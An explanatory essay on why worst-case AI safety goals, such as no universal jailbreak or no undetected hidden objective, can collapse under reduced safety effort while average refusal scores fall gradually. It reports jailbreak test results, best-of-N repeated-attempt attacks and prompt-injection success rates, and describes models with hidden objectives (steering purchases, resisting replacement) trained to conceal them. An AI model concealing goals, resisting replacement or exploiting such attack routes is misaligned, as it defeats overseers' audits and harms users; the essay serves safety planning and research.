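# Why worst-case safety properties collapse under partial effort while average scores decline gradually

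## Worst-case properties, average scores and partial effort

AI developers set two broad kinds of safety goals. Some concern an average, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Others fail if there is a single exception, such as the goal that no reusable method gets past the safeguards, or that no concealed aim goes unnoticed before release. Both kinds of goal take computing power, data, staff and time, and a developer may end up with less of these than it planned for. How much protection the developer still gets depends on the kind of goal and on how protection builds up as the work goes on.

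### Two tests of safeguards

In May 2026 the AI research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused all direct harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers then tried three simple attacks. One had already been shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on the new model and drew harmful answers to 100% of requests. Another attack, which relied on a false claim of authority, reached 99.6%, as did a third that needed deeper access to the conversation. No attack fell below 98% in any domain. The public attack took an attacker about 15 minutes, and the other two took about 45 and 150 minutes. The model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology,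 chemistry and coding while under attack, so the harmful answers were not garbled.

Six months later, FAR.AI found much the same pattern in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. Under one fixed attack, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests, and the attack worked in every threat domain they tested.

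A *jailbreak* is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards, the measures a developer builds around it to stop dangerous output. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of a public ranking of safeguards, gives as examples training the model to refuse, screening both requests and answers, and checking the model's reasoning before any answer reaches the user. A *universal jailbreak* is a single reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, which FAR.AI sets at more than three quarters. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines the term more loosely, as a technique that overrides safeguards across a range of harmful request categories. All three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the one on Kimi K3.1 Pro easily exceed FAR.AI's threshold. They are worse than a jailbreak that happens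 to work on one request because someone has to find them only once, and the public DeepSeek attack was found before the model was released.

### Averages and worst cases

Both models look excellent on the refusal rate for direct requests, which is an *average-case metric*, meaning a score averaged over many cases. But both fail to meet the standard "no universal jailbreak exists", which is a *worst-case property*, meaning it holds only if no case in a stated set fails.

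In FAR.AI's tests, the *attack success rate* is the share of attacked requests that yield the harmful result, which makes it an average over requests. Other researchers count the share of attack attempts that succeed, and the two measures can differ considerably for the same model. The worst-case measure is the highest rate across attacks. If a tester mixes 97 direct requests with one request under each of the three DeepSeek attacks, the refusal rate for the mixture is about 97%, and adding more direct requests would raise it further. The highest attack success rate stays at 100% whatever the mix.

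Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give exact versions of these ideas. They start from the chance *p* that a given request draws a harmful output, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. For *n* requests with chances *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, they define

- worst-query risk, the largest of the *p* values;
- behaviour frequency, the share of requests whose *p* exceeds a chosen threshold;
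- aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output when each request gets one answer, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Two invented models show how much these metrics can differ. Each receives 1,000 harmful requests. Model A has a 0.3% chance of failing on every request, while model B is safe on 997 requests and always fails on the other three. Both have the same average failure rate, 0.3%, but the worst-query risk is 0.3% for model A and 100% for model B. If the threshold for behaviour frequency is one half, model A scores zero and model B scores 0.3%. Aggregate risk is about 95% for model A (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) and 100% for model B.

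Jones and colleagues assume that requests arrive at random from the same pool before and after release. This assumption fits accidents and unskilled misuse better than it fits a determined attacker. Someone who knows one of model B's three bad requests will go straight to it, which makes the average irrelevant. Model A is safer against such an attacker only if the attacker gives up quickly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that unmodified harmful requests had a low success rate in a single response but a substantially higher one over 100 repetitions. In an informal check by hand, roughly 42% of 50 harmful goals succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. That figure rests on one author's subjective judgement, so it is best read as a sign that the effect is not tiny. A refusal on the first try is therefore weak evidence that a request is safe.

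A worst-case property also means little until someone states the set of cases. For example, FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collects 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by experts against four leading models of July 2026. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, so the worst-case property failed even though about 94% of the random combinations were not universal. The team found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with either method.

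None of the 1,500 attacks in the test was a universal jailbreak for either of those two models, but this doesn't establish that none exists among the 100 million combinations. Finding none in 1,000 random tries is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. If the 1,000 were a fair sample, up to about 300,000 of the untested combinations could be universal jailbreaks, though there may be none. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and they are clear that passing their standard does not guarantee a secure model. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though the expert time needed is growing for certain models and categories.

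An *attack route* is one distinct way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Coverage* is the share of attack routes, or of hidden flaws, that the developer has found and closed. Coverage can rise while the worst-case property stays false. Something like this happened between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older model and none on the newer one. In the other four domains, they found at least as many on the newer model as on the older one. A developer could report success against those attacks if its stated goal covered only biology, but not if it covered all five domains.

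### Hidden objectives

Worst-case properties also arise without an attacker. A *hidden objective* is a goal that a model pursues but that its developers did not intend and ordinary tests do not detect.

Suppose a model advises hospitals on which equipment to buy, and training has accidentally given it the aim of steering large orders towards one manufacturer. Its comparisons are fair on small orders. The developer checks 10,000 recommendations, only 20 of which concern large orders. Even if the model gets all 20 wrong, it scores 99.8% and the errors look like ordinary noise, although the hospitals lose money on their large orders, which matter most.

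An *audit* is a search of a model for hidden objectives or other concealed flaws. Researchers practise on models in which they have planted a flaw. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked. Some behaviours, such as flattery, turn up in many ordinary replies. Others, such as a secret loyalty to a country, may surface only in particular situations, and these are closer to the hospital case. A planted behaviour need not have a goal behind it, but searching for one is similar to searching for a hidden objective.

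If a model has three hidden objectives and an audit finds two, coverage is two thirds, but the statement "no hidden objective went unnoticed" is false. The failure can also go undetected. A jailbreak usually comes to light because someone uses or publishes it, but the hospital model could keep steering orders for years without anyone having a reason to look.

### Effort and the effort curve

*Effort* here means the compute, data, staff or time that a developer or auditor spends on a safety method. The 15 minutes for the public DeepSeek attack, the expert time that AISI records and the dollar prices that FAR.AI puts on breaking each model all measure what the attacker spends. These figures help gauge how much protection exists, but not how much effort went into building it.

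If anyone can download a model's weights, the timing of safety work matters as well as the amount. A developer can make up for reduced safety work later on a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall or patch copies that other people have downloaded. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Moonshot planned to publish the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). FAR.AI published its attack results on 9 November, five days after that date.

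The *effort curve* shows how the level of a safety property depends on the effort spent. For an average-case metric, the level is the score. A worst-case property is either true or false, so it needs a graded stand-in, such as the chance that it holds or the success rate of the best attack a tester can find. In a *gradual fall*, protection drops roughly in proportion to the effort removed, while in a *threshold fall*, most protection disappears when effort drops below a certain point. The invented figures below give the chance that a model has no universal jailbreak in some stated set, for three possible effort curves.

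| Effort kept | Gradual fall | Threshold fall, early | Threshold fall, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% | 89% |
| 50% | 45% | 12% | 87% |
| 25% | 23% | 4% | 80% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every column has the same values at full effort and at no effort, but the advice to a budget-holder differs completely in between. Cutting a quarter of the effort lowers the value by 22 percentage points under the gradual fall and by only one or two under either threshold fall. Cutting half lowers it by 45 points under the gradual fall, and by 78 or 3 under the threshold falls, depending on where the threshold lies. A threshold fall is therefore not always worse than a gradual one, because a cut that stays above the threshold has little effect. However, the person making the cut seldom knows where the threshold is.

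### One hole, or a sudden fall?

People often conflate two claims when they argue about safety budgets. The *single-hole claim* is that one hole can defeat the protection. The *threshold claim* is that protection falls abruptly as effort is cut. People who conflate them may infer from the first claim that doing 80% of the work is almost as bad as doing none.

Even if a single hole defeats a protection completely, the protection doesn't necessarily fall abruptly when effort is cut. If a model has exactly one attack route, and a team's chance of closing it grows in proportion to the days it works, reaching 90% after ten days, then five days of work give a 45% chance. The chance falls gradually, in proportion to the effort. An average score can also fall abruptly, even though no single hole determines it. For example, a refusal rate might stay at 98% as the developer cuts the safety training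 data from 5,000 examples to 1,000, then drop to 40% at 100 examples. Whether many holes together turn a gradual fall into an abrupt one depends on how partial work adds up.

The FAR.AI tests are good evidence for the single-hole claim, because a model that refused every direct request failed against one attack that was free to copy. Struppek and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards "collapsed almost completely", which fairly describes the results. But the attack changed between the 0% and 100% results, while DeepSeek's effort stayed the same, because both results came from the same finished model. Each FAR.AI test therefore supplies only one point on an effort curve, at an unmeasured level of effort, and isn't direct evidence for or against the threshold claim.

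Ranking models from different companies would not show what any one company would lose by spending half as much on safety, because the models differ in much besides safety spending. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* does attribute the most robust safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, which fits the idea that more effort produces stronger safeguards.

Moonshot's own figures come a little closer. The lab removed cyberattack-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before the open release. Constantin reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released version solved 81%. This is the right kind of comparison because it tests one model with and without a particular safety measure. However, it has only two points, which could fit any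 of the three shapes in the table. It is also an average over tasks, and it measures what the model can do, whereas FAR.AI measured whether the safeguards hold.

Testing the threshold claim requires applying the same safety method to the same model at several levels of effort, such as full, half, a quarter and a tenth, and running the same attacks or the same audit at each level. Several runs at each level would also help, because finding a single failure by luck can change the result for a worst-case property.

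Anyone judging a cut to safety work should first establish what must hold, over which cases, and how partial work contributes to that goal. They can then calculate how much protection they would expect to lose and compare that with what researchers have measured. The measurements differ depending on whether the cut affects training compute and data, testing time and staff, or the search for hidden objectives. Knowing where protection declines gradually is just as useful, because a smaller budget still buys a fair share of the safety there. They need all of this before they can sensibly divide the remaining money, and they should give the evidence no more weight than it justifies.

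## Stating the safety goal and finding how partial work adds up

A safety goal is easier to judge when it includes a *quantifier*, a word or phrase specifying how many cases must go right. "The model is robust to jailbreaks" has no quantifier, so nobody can tell what would count as missing it. A developer might promise that the model refuses 99% of harmful requests on average, that every attack route in a stated set fails, or that at least one check catches each harmful answer. These are different goals, even if the same safeguards serve all of them.

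The sentence also has to name the parts that the quantifier counts, such as requests, attack routes, filters or hidden objectives. The quantifier and the parts together show how separate pieces of work combine. Economists worked out the main ways contributions can combine decades ago for public goods such as flood defences, which many people contribute to and everyone shares.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

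Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) considered two alternatives. Under the *weakest-link rule*, the amount is the smallest contribution, and under the *best-shot rule*, it is the largest. The weakest-link rule tends to apply when each person has a veto over the total, like someone responsible for one link of a chain. The best-shot rule tends to apply when there is a single prize of overwhelming importance and anyone's effort might win it.

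Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics* retells Hirshleifer's story of Anarchia, an island where each family maintains its own section of the flood wall. The island is only as safe as the laziest family's section. By contrast, a city under missile attack needs only one good defensive shot.

Varian (2002), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems and illustrated them with a city wall. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, the rule is total effort. If the defence depends on the wall's lowest point, the rule is weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the rule is best shot. For two people with efforts *x*₁ and *x*₂, the results are *x*₁ + *x*₂, min(*x*₁, *x*₂) and max(*x*₁, *x*₂), respectively. Varian notes that many systems mix these cases.

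Suppose three builders work for nine, six and one days respectively. The table shows the result under each rule, before and after each of three different cuts.

| Days worked | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 6, 1 | 16 | 1 | 9 |
| 4, 6, 1 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| 9, 6, 0 | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| 4.5, 3, 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Under the weakest-link rule, taking five days from the hardest-working builder does no harm, while taking one day from the builder who worked least removes all protection. But when all three builders halve their work, the result halves under every rule. The weakest-link rule therefore makes the outcome very sensitive to whose work is cut, but it doesn't by itself cause a sudden drop at a threshold.

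Varian also assumes that the chance of success rises with combined effort, and that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. On those assumptions, a small cut from a high level of effort does little damage under any of the rules. Protection would drop sharply at a threshold only if it depended on effort in some other way.

### Adding people and adding parts

Varian also examined what happens as more people share the work. Everyone in the model values a working system equally, but some find the work harder than others, and each person decides alone how much to do. Under total effort, the person who finds the work easiest does all of it and the rest free-ride. Reliability rises as the group grows, because a larger group is likely to include someone who finds the work even easier. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than the person who finds the work hardest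 is willing to do. Reliability therefore falls in larger groups, which are likely to include someone who finds the work harder still.

For example, if costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the lowest and highest costs average about 1.33 and 1.67 in a group of two, and 1.1 and 1.9 in a group of nine. If everyone has the same cost, the reliability people choose for themselves doesn't change with group size under either rule.

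The finding also depends on people choosing their own effort. In Varian's equations, a planner who could set everyone's effort under the weakest-link rule would base it on the average cost, which does not tend to rise as the group grows. A single safety team with a competent manager is closer to this planned case, so the finding applies better to separate organisations that each control one safeguard, such as a model developer, a cloud host and a business customer.

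Anderson argues that a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, while testing may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, and security may also depend on one outstanding architect. Growing software companies therefore end up hiring more testers and fewer but more competent programmers. By the early 2000s, Microsoft had more test engineers than software engineers.

If a developer gives a model a new tool that opens another attack route, the minimum protection across routes can fall or stay the same but cannot rise. A new check can only raise the maximum across checks or leave it unchanged, and a new kind of request can move the average score across requests either way. A developer can therefore lose worst-case protection without cutting its safety budget, by releasing a product with more attack routes.

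### When the parts multiply

The minimum depends only on the worst part, but several imperfect parts can do more damage together than the worst one does alone. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production as a series of tasks, any of which can ruin the product if done wrong. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned in the cold at launch.

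In Kremer's model each worker does one task and has a quality *q*, the expected share of the product's full value that survives that task. With *n* tasks, expected output is

*k*ᵅ × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *nB*

where *k* is the amount of capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and *B* is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when nobody makes a mistake. The part that matters for safety is the product of the *q* values. With ten tasks at 0.99 each, about 90% of the value survives. At 0.95 each the figure is 60%, and at 0.90 it is 35%. A drop of nine percentage points in every part thus costs 55 points overall, whereas the minimum would fall by only nine. If any one *q* is zero, nothing survives.

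Multiplication also makes the value of fixing one part depend on the state of the others. If nine tasks are at 0.95, raising the tenth from 0.5 to 1 adds about 32 percentage points to the result. If the other nine are at 0.5, the same improvement adds about a tenth of a point. This is one way effort spread thinly over many parts can achieve very little.

Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent and that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. The second assumption is often too strict for safeguards, since a filter on a model's answers can stop something that its refusal training let through. In economics too, *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links* reports that effects of this kind are often smaller than expected, partly because producers can substitute one thing for another. When one safeguard can make up for another's failure,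 multiplying their success rates understates the protection they provide.

Kremer's model also assumes that firms care only about expected value, which matters more for safety than for business. Under this assumption, a worker who always preserves 95% of the product's value is as good as one who does a perfect job 95% of the time and ruins the product otherwise. But a filter that always removes 95% of the dangerous detail from an answer is very different from one that lets the whole answer through one time in 20, because an attacker may be able to get past the second filter just by trying repeatedly.

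### Classifying safety goals

These rules cover most of the goals that AI developers set.

| Goal | What must happen | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A high refusal score | The model refuses requests on average | Total effort across requests |
| No universal jailbreak | Every attack route fails | Weakest link across routes |
| Detecting one hidden objective | At least one audit method finds it | Best shot across methods |
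| Detecting all hidden objectives | For every objective, at least one method finds it | Weakest link across objectives |
| Stopping a harmful answer with layered filters | At least one filter stops it | Best shot across filters, if their weaknesses are independent |

A refusal score belongs under total effort because it is an average, the sum of the results divided by the number of cases. Better results on one kind of request can therefore offset worse results on another. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) also write the total-effort rule as an average in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*.

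Even so, an average can be taken over tasks that each have a stricter goal. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools over long tasks, measures how often a model refuses a dangerous request but later carries it out. Within each task, the refusal has to hold through every later turn, which is a weakest-link goal, and the benchmark averages the results over tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way after 47% of its initial refusals and Mistral Large 3 after 60%. Claude Opus 4.6 initially refused in 76% of the adversarial tasks and gave way after only 8% of those refusals, so it refused and held firm in about 70% of tasks. A budget-holder who sees only the initial refusal rate won't know whether a cut has made the model more likely to give way later.

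Preventing every universal jailbreak is a weakest-link goal because the attacker can choose the route. A single open route would matter less if jailbreaks made a model much less capable, but that protection is weakening. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using five benchmarks. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance when jailbroken, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost only 7.7%. The strongest jailbreak against the filters in use caused almost no loss. One open route can therefore give an attacker nearly all of a strong model's capability, however well the other routes are blocked.

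How partial work adds up depends on which graded measure stands in for the safety goal. The success rate of the best attack depends only on the most vulnerable route. If success on each route is independent, the chance that the developer has closed every route is the product of the chances of closing each one, as in Kremer's model. With 20 routes and a 95% chance of closing each, the chance of closing them all is only 36%.

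#### Audits

To detect one hidden objective, an audit needs only one method that works, provided the developer acts on what that method finds. The best-shot rule no longer applies if four methods find nothing, a fifth finds a hidden objective, and the team goes with the majority. Detecting every hidden objective is harder. The invented figures below give each method's chance of detecting each of three objectives.

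| Hidden objective | Method A | Method B | Method C | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring a supplier | 90% | 30% | 20% | 90% |
| Flattering officials | 20% | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Resisting replacement | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

Dropping method C lowers the average of the last column from 70% to 60%, but it lowers the chance of detecting the best-hidden objective from 40% to 10%. No amount of extra success with method A on the supplier case would make up for that, even though method C's best result of only 40% makes it look like the obvious one to cut. Each AuditBench model has one planted behaviour, so success on these models is stronger evidence that an audit can detect a single flaw than that it would find every flaw in a model with several.

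Best-shot goals also give people a reason to leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding is greatest under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule. A developer that relies on several audit teams, any of which might catch a flaw, should therefore check that each one is doing the difficult searching.

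#### Layered filters

A harmful answer has to get past every filter to reach the user, so any one filter can stop it. TU Delft's textbook chapter *System Reliability* calls this a parallel system, one that fails only if all its components fail. If three filters each miss 10% of harmful answers and their misses are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. If all three miss the same 10%, the second and third filters add nothing. With weaker positive dependence between the misses, the system is still more likely to fail than if they were independent.

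Some evidence suggests that safeguards share weaknesses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that 200 of 480 adversarial requests, or 41.7%, defeated three models at once. The worst model failed on 73.3% of requests. Even if the other two had failed just as often, independent failures would have produced a joint rate of only about 39% (0.733³), so the failures must overlap to some extent. These were three separate models, and filters within one system could overlap more or less. A developer should therefore measure how often its filters fail together before multiplying their miss rates.

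Filters still leave a weakest-link problem across attack routes, because an attacker will look for the route that even the best filter blocks poorly. Similarly, the audit is least likely to find the objective that even the best method detects poorly.

### Worst-case targets and acceptable results

Whether a goal must hold in every case or only on average depends partly on who or what selects the cases. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst. One is that an opponent is searching for failures. If a misaligned model is trying to get through training undetected, Shlegeris argues, removing only some of its available strategies achieves very little. Another is that most of the possible outcomes are bad. Ordinary training doesn't search for misaligned models, so the chance of getting one depends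 on how common they are among the models that training could produce, and the mere existence of a rare bad possibility matters much less.

This distinction divides the hidden-objective problem in two. The chance that training creates a hidden objective is a question of frequency, but once a model has one and is working to conceal it, the audit faces an opponent. Shlegeris's claim about partial work is strongest if the remaining strategies are as easy to use as the ones developers removed. If they are harder, removing the easy ones still helps, and some attackers will give up, a possibility Varian also models.

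Commenters on the post disagreed about whether worst-case problems are easy or hard. One wrote that the worst-case assumption is often far easier to think about than a realistic one, and that proofs about average behaviour often come long after proofs about the worst case. Another objected that worst-case problems in machine learning are usually impossible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which roughly means that no learning method beats the others across all possible problems. A further reply used the same theorem to argue the opposite, that the worst-case problem is trivial because brute-force search already does as well as anything can.

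The commenters largely resolved this by distinguishing the best achievable result from an acceptable one. The design with the best worst case may be easy to find but still unacceptable. For instance, a model that refuses every request has a perfect worst-case refusal rate but is useless. The problem becomes hard when the model must also answer harmless questions well.

For acceptable results, a simple inequality settles which target is more demanding. Let *f*(*θ*, *x*) be the score of design *θ* in case *x*, with higher scores being better. Then, for any design,

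minₓ *f*(*θ*, *x*) ≤ averageₓ *f*(*θ*, *x*)

because no case scores below the minimum, so the average can't either. If a design scores at least 95% in its worst case, it must score at least 95% on average. The reverse is false: model B in the earlier example had a high average and a worst case of zero. Every design that meets the worst-case target therefore also meets the average one, and the cheapest way of meeting the worst-case target can't cost less than the cheapest way of meeting the average.

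Worst-case and average targets must be compared using the same cases, measure and pass mark, since a developer might well find 90% in the worst case easier to reach than 99% on average. The inequality also concerns the effort needed to reach a target, so it can't be used to determine whether protection would fall gradually or abruptly if that effort were cut.

One reply suggested a middle course, borrowed from engineers who measure the delay that a given percentage of web requests stay below. An equivalent safety goal would be "99% of attack routes fail". Like an average, such a goal works better for accidents than for determined attackers.

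## Calculating how far protection falls

The effort curve for closing every attack route depends on how the chance of closing each route changes with the effort spent on it. Under a simple assumption about that relationship, halving the effort barely lowers average coverage but almost eliminates the chance of closing every route.

### From effort per route to closing every route

Let *n* be the number of routes and *e* the effort the developer spends on each. Suppose each day of work on an open route has the same chance of closing it, however many days came before. The chance of closing a given route is then

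*c* = 1 − exp(−*e*/*k*)

where exp(*x*) is 2.718 raised to the power *x*, and *k* sets how fast effort pays off. Effort equal to *k* gives a 63% chance of closing the route. Each additional 2.3*k* makes it ten times less likely that the route stays open, so *c* is 90% at 2.3*k*, 99% at 4.6*k*, 99.9% at 6.9*k* and 99.99% at 9.2*k*.

Average coverage is also *c*. If the *n* routes are independent, the chance of closing all of them is *c*ⁿ. The figures for 1,000 routes are below.

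| Effort kept | Effort per route | Average coverage | Average number of open routes | Chance that no route is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.2*k* | 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 90% | 8.3*k* | 99.97% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 75% | 6.9*k* | 99.9% | 1 | 36% |
| 60% | 5.5*k* | 99.6% | 4 | 2% |
| 50% | 4.6*k* | 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 25% | 2.3*k* | 90% | 100 | effectively zero |

Halving the effort lowers coverage by about one percentage point, so a report that tracks the average shows only a small loss. With 1,000 routes, however, that leaves about ten open, and the chance that none is open falls from 90% to 0.004%.

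The threshold comes from the fourth column. On average *n* × exp(−*e*/*k*) routes stay open, and when coverage is high, the chance that none does is close to

exp(−*n* × exp(−*e*/*k*))

The average number of open routes is one when *e* = *k* ln *n*, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 routes, this effort is 6.9*k*, and the chance that every route is closed is about 37%. Several routes are almost certainly open at much lower effort, and probably none are at much higher effort.

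The chance falls steeply around this point, but not all at once. It is 95% at about 9.9*k* and 5% at about 5.8*k*, so a developer would have to cut its effort by 41% to go from one to the other. At the steepest point, the chance falls at a rate of 37 percentage points per *k* of effort removed. A developer can therefore cut its effort by 5% from almost any point on the curve without losing protection, but a 40% cut is usually too large.

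As the number of routes grows, protection falls more sharply relative to the budget, but this effect increases slowly. The budgets that give 5% and 95% protection stay about 4*k* apart, while the threshold rises with ln *n*. Lowering protection from 95% to 5% takes a budget cut of 74% with ten routes, 41% with 1,000 and 24% with a million.

If a product update doubles the number of routes from 1,000 to 2,000 and the safety budget stays the same, effort per route falls from 9.2*k* to 4.6*k*. The chance of closing every route drops to about two in a billion.

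### Repeated attempts

Similar arithmetic applies to an attacker who tries the same thing many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once if *p* is 0.01%, and a 63% chance if *p* is 0.1%. If a cut in safety work raises *p* from 0.01% to 0.1%, a test with one attempt per request would show refusals falling from 99.99% to 99.9%, while the risk from this attacker would rise more than sixfold. When *N* × *p* is well below one, the risk is roughly equal to it, so an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts cancels out a tenfold reduction in *p*.

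VentureBeat reports figures of this kind for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The figures come from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

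If testers make 200 attempts and none succeeds, *p* could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. A test with no successes therefore supports a claim of protection against roughly as many attempts as the testers made, but not against many times more.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. Attackers who study each refusal and adjust their next attempt break this assumption, so a *p* measured on first attempts will probably understate the risk they pose.

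Errors in judging the answers can bias the result in the other direction. If an automated judge wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless answers as harmful, 63% of requests will appear to succeed within 1,000 attempts, even against a model that never fails. In the 100-repetition test from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a check for refusal phrases marked every request as broken at least once, while a trained classifier marked 80% and a stricter evaluator marked 50%. A developer comparing repeated-attempt figures from before and after a cut should check that the same judge produced both.

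### Requests of unequal difficulty

The graphical-interface figures don't fit the formula with a single *p*, probably because some targets are much harder to break than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time, yet 200 attempts reached only 78.6%.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) shows the same pattern for an automated attack that resubmits a request in randomly varied forms until one gets through. The researchers used 159 harmful requests and checked apparent successes by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. Under the attack, it complied with 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. If all the requests had been equally hard, the 41% figure would imply a per-attempt success rate *p* of about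 0.5%, and the model would have complied with practically every request within 1,000 attempts.

When some requests are harder to break than others, the share broken grows more slowly as attempts increase. Suppose a third of requests have a *p* of 10%, another third 0.1% and the rest 0.001%. Ten attempts per request break 22% of them, 1,000 attempts break 55% and 100,000 attempts break 88%. Each hundredfold increase in attempts adds about 33 percentage points, mostly from the next group of requests. If every request had a *p* of 0.1%, the same numbers of attempts would break 1%, 63% and all of them.

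Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general case. For any single request, the chance of surviving *N* attempts is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially. Averaged over many requests, however, the share still unbroken can follow a *power law*, shrinking in proportion to *N* raised to a fixed negative power:

share unbroken ≈ *A* × *N*⁻ᵇ

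Here *A* and *b* are constants. If *b* is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the unbroken share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears exactly when the requests include enough very hard ones, meaning that the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p* raised to the power *b* − 1. As the attacker makes more attempts, the easy requests get broken and the average depends on ever harder ones.

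This result also explains an exception in the data from Hughes and colleagues. Attack success against Llama 3 8B, a small open model, grew faster than a power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the available attempts, so no very hard requests slowed the growth of the average success rate.

### The dispute over the power law

The exact form of the law matters because testers usually can't make as many attempts as attackers can, so they measure the results of a small number and extrapolate.

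Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that *p* varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between zero and one. The share of requests that survive then follows a power law when the number of attempts is large. If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and the exponent is 0.5, then 40% × (100/1,000)^0.5, or about 13%, should survive 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the method predicted attack success rates at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the repeated-attempt formula gave an average error of 12 points. This simpler method tends to understate the risk because it treats a request that survived 100 attempts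 as unbreakable.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. A developer that tests only single attempts could protect against the wrong attack.

Two other groups published different forms in 2026. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, accept the power law when the attack is weak compared with the model's safety training. Under strong attacks, they find an additional exponential term:

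share unbroken ≈ *C* × *N*⁻ᵛ × exp(−*μN*)

The constant *μ* depends on the safest request in the set. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, *μ* is zero and the power law remains. If a strong attack gives even the safest request a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, fewer than 1% of requests can survive 500 attempts. In the experiments, the power law held under attack for the stronger of two models but broke down for the weaker one, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

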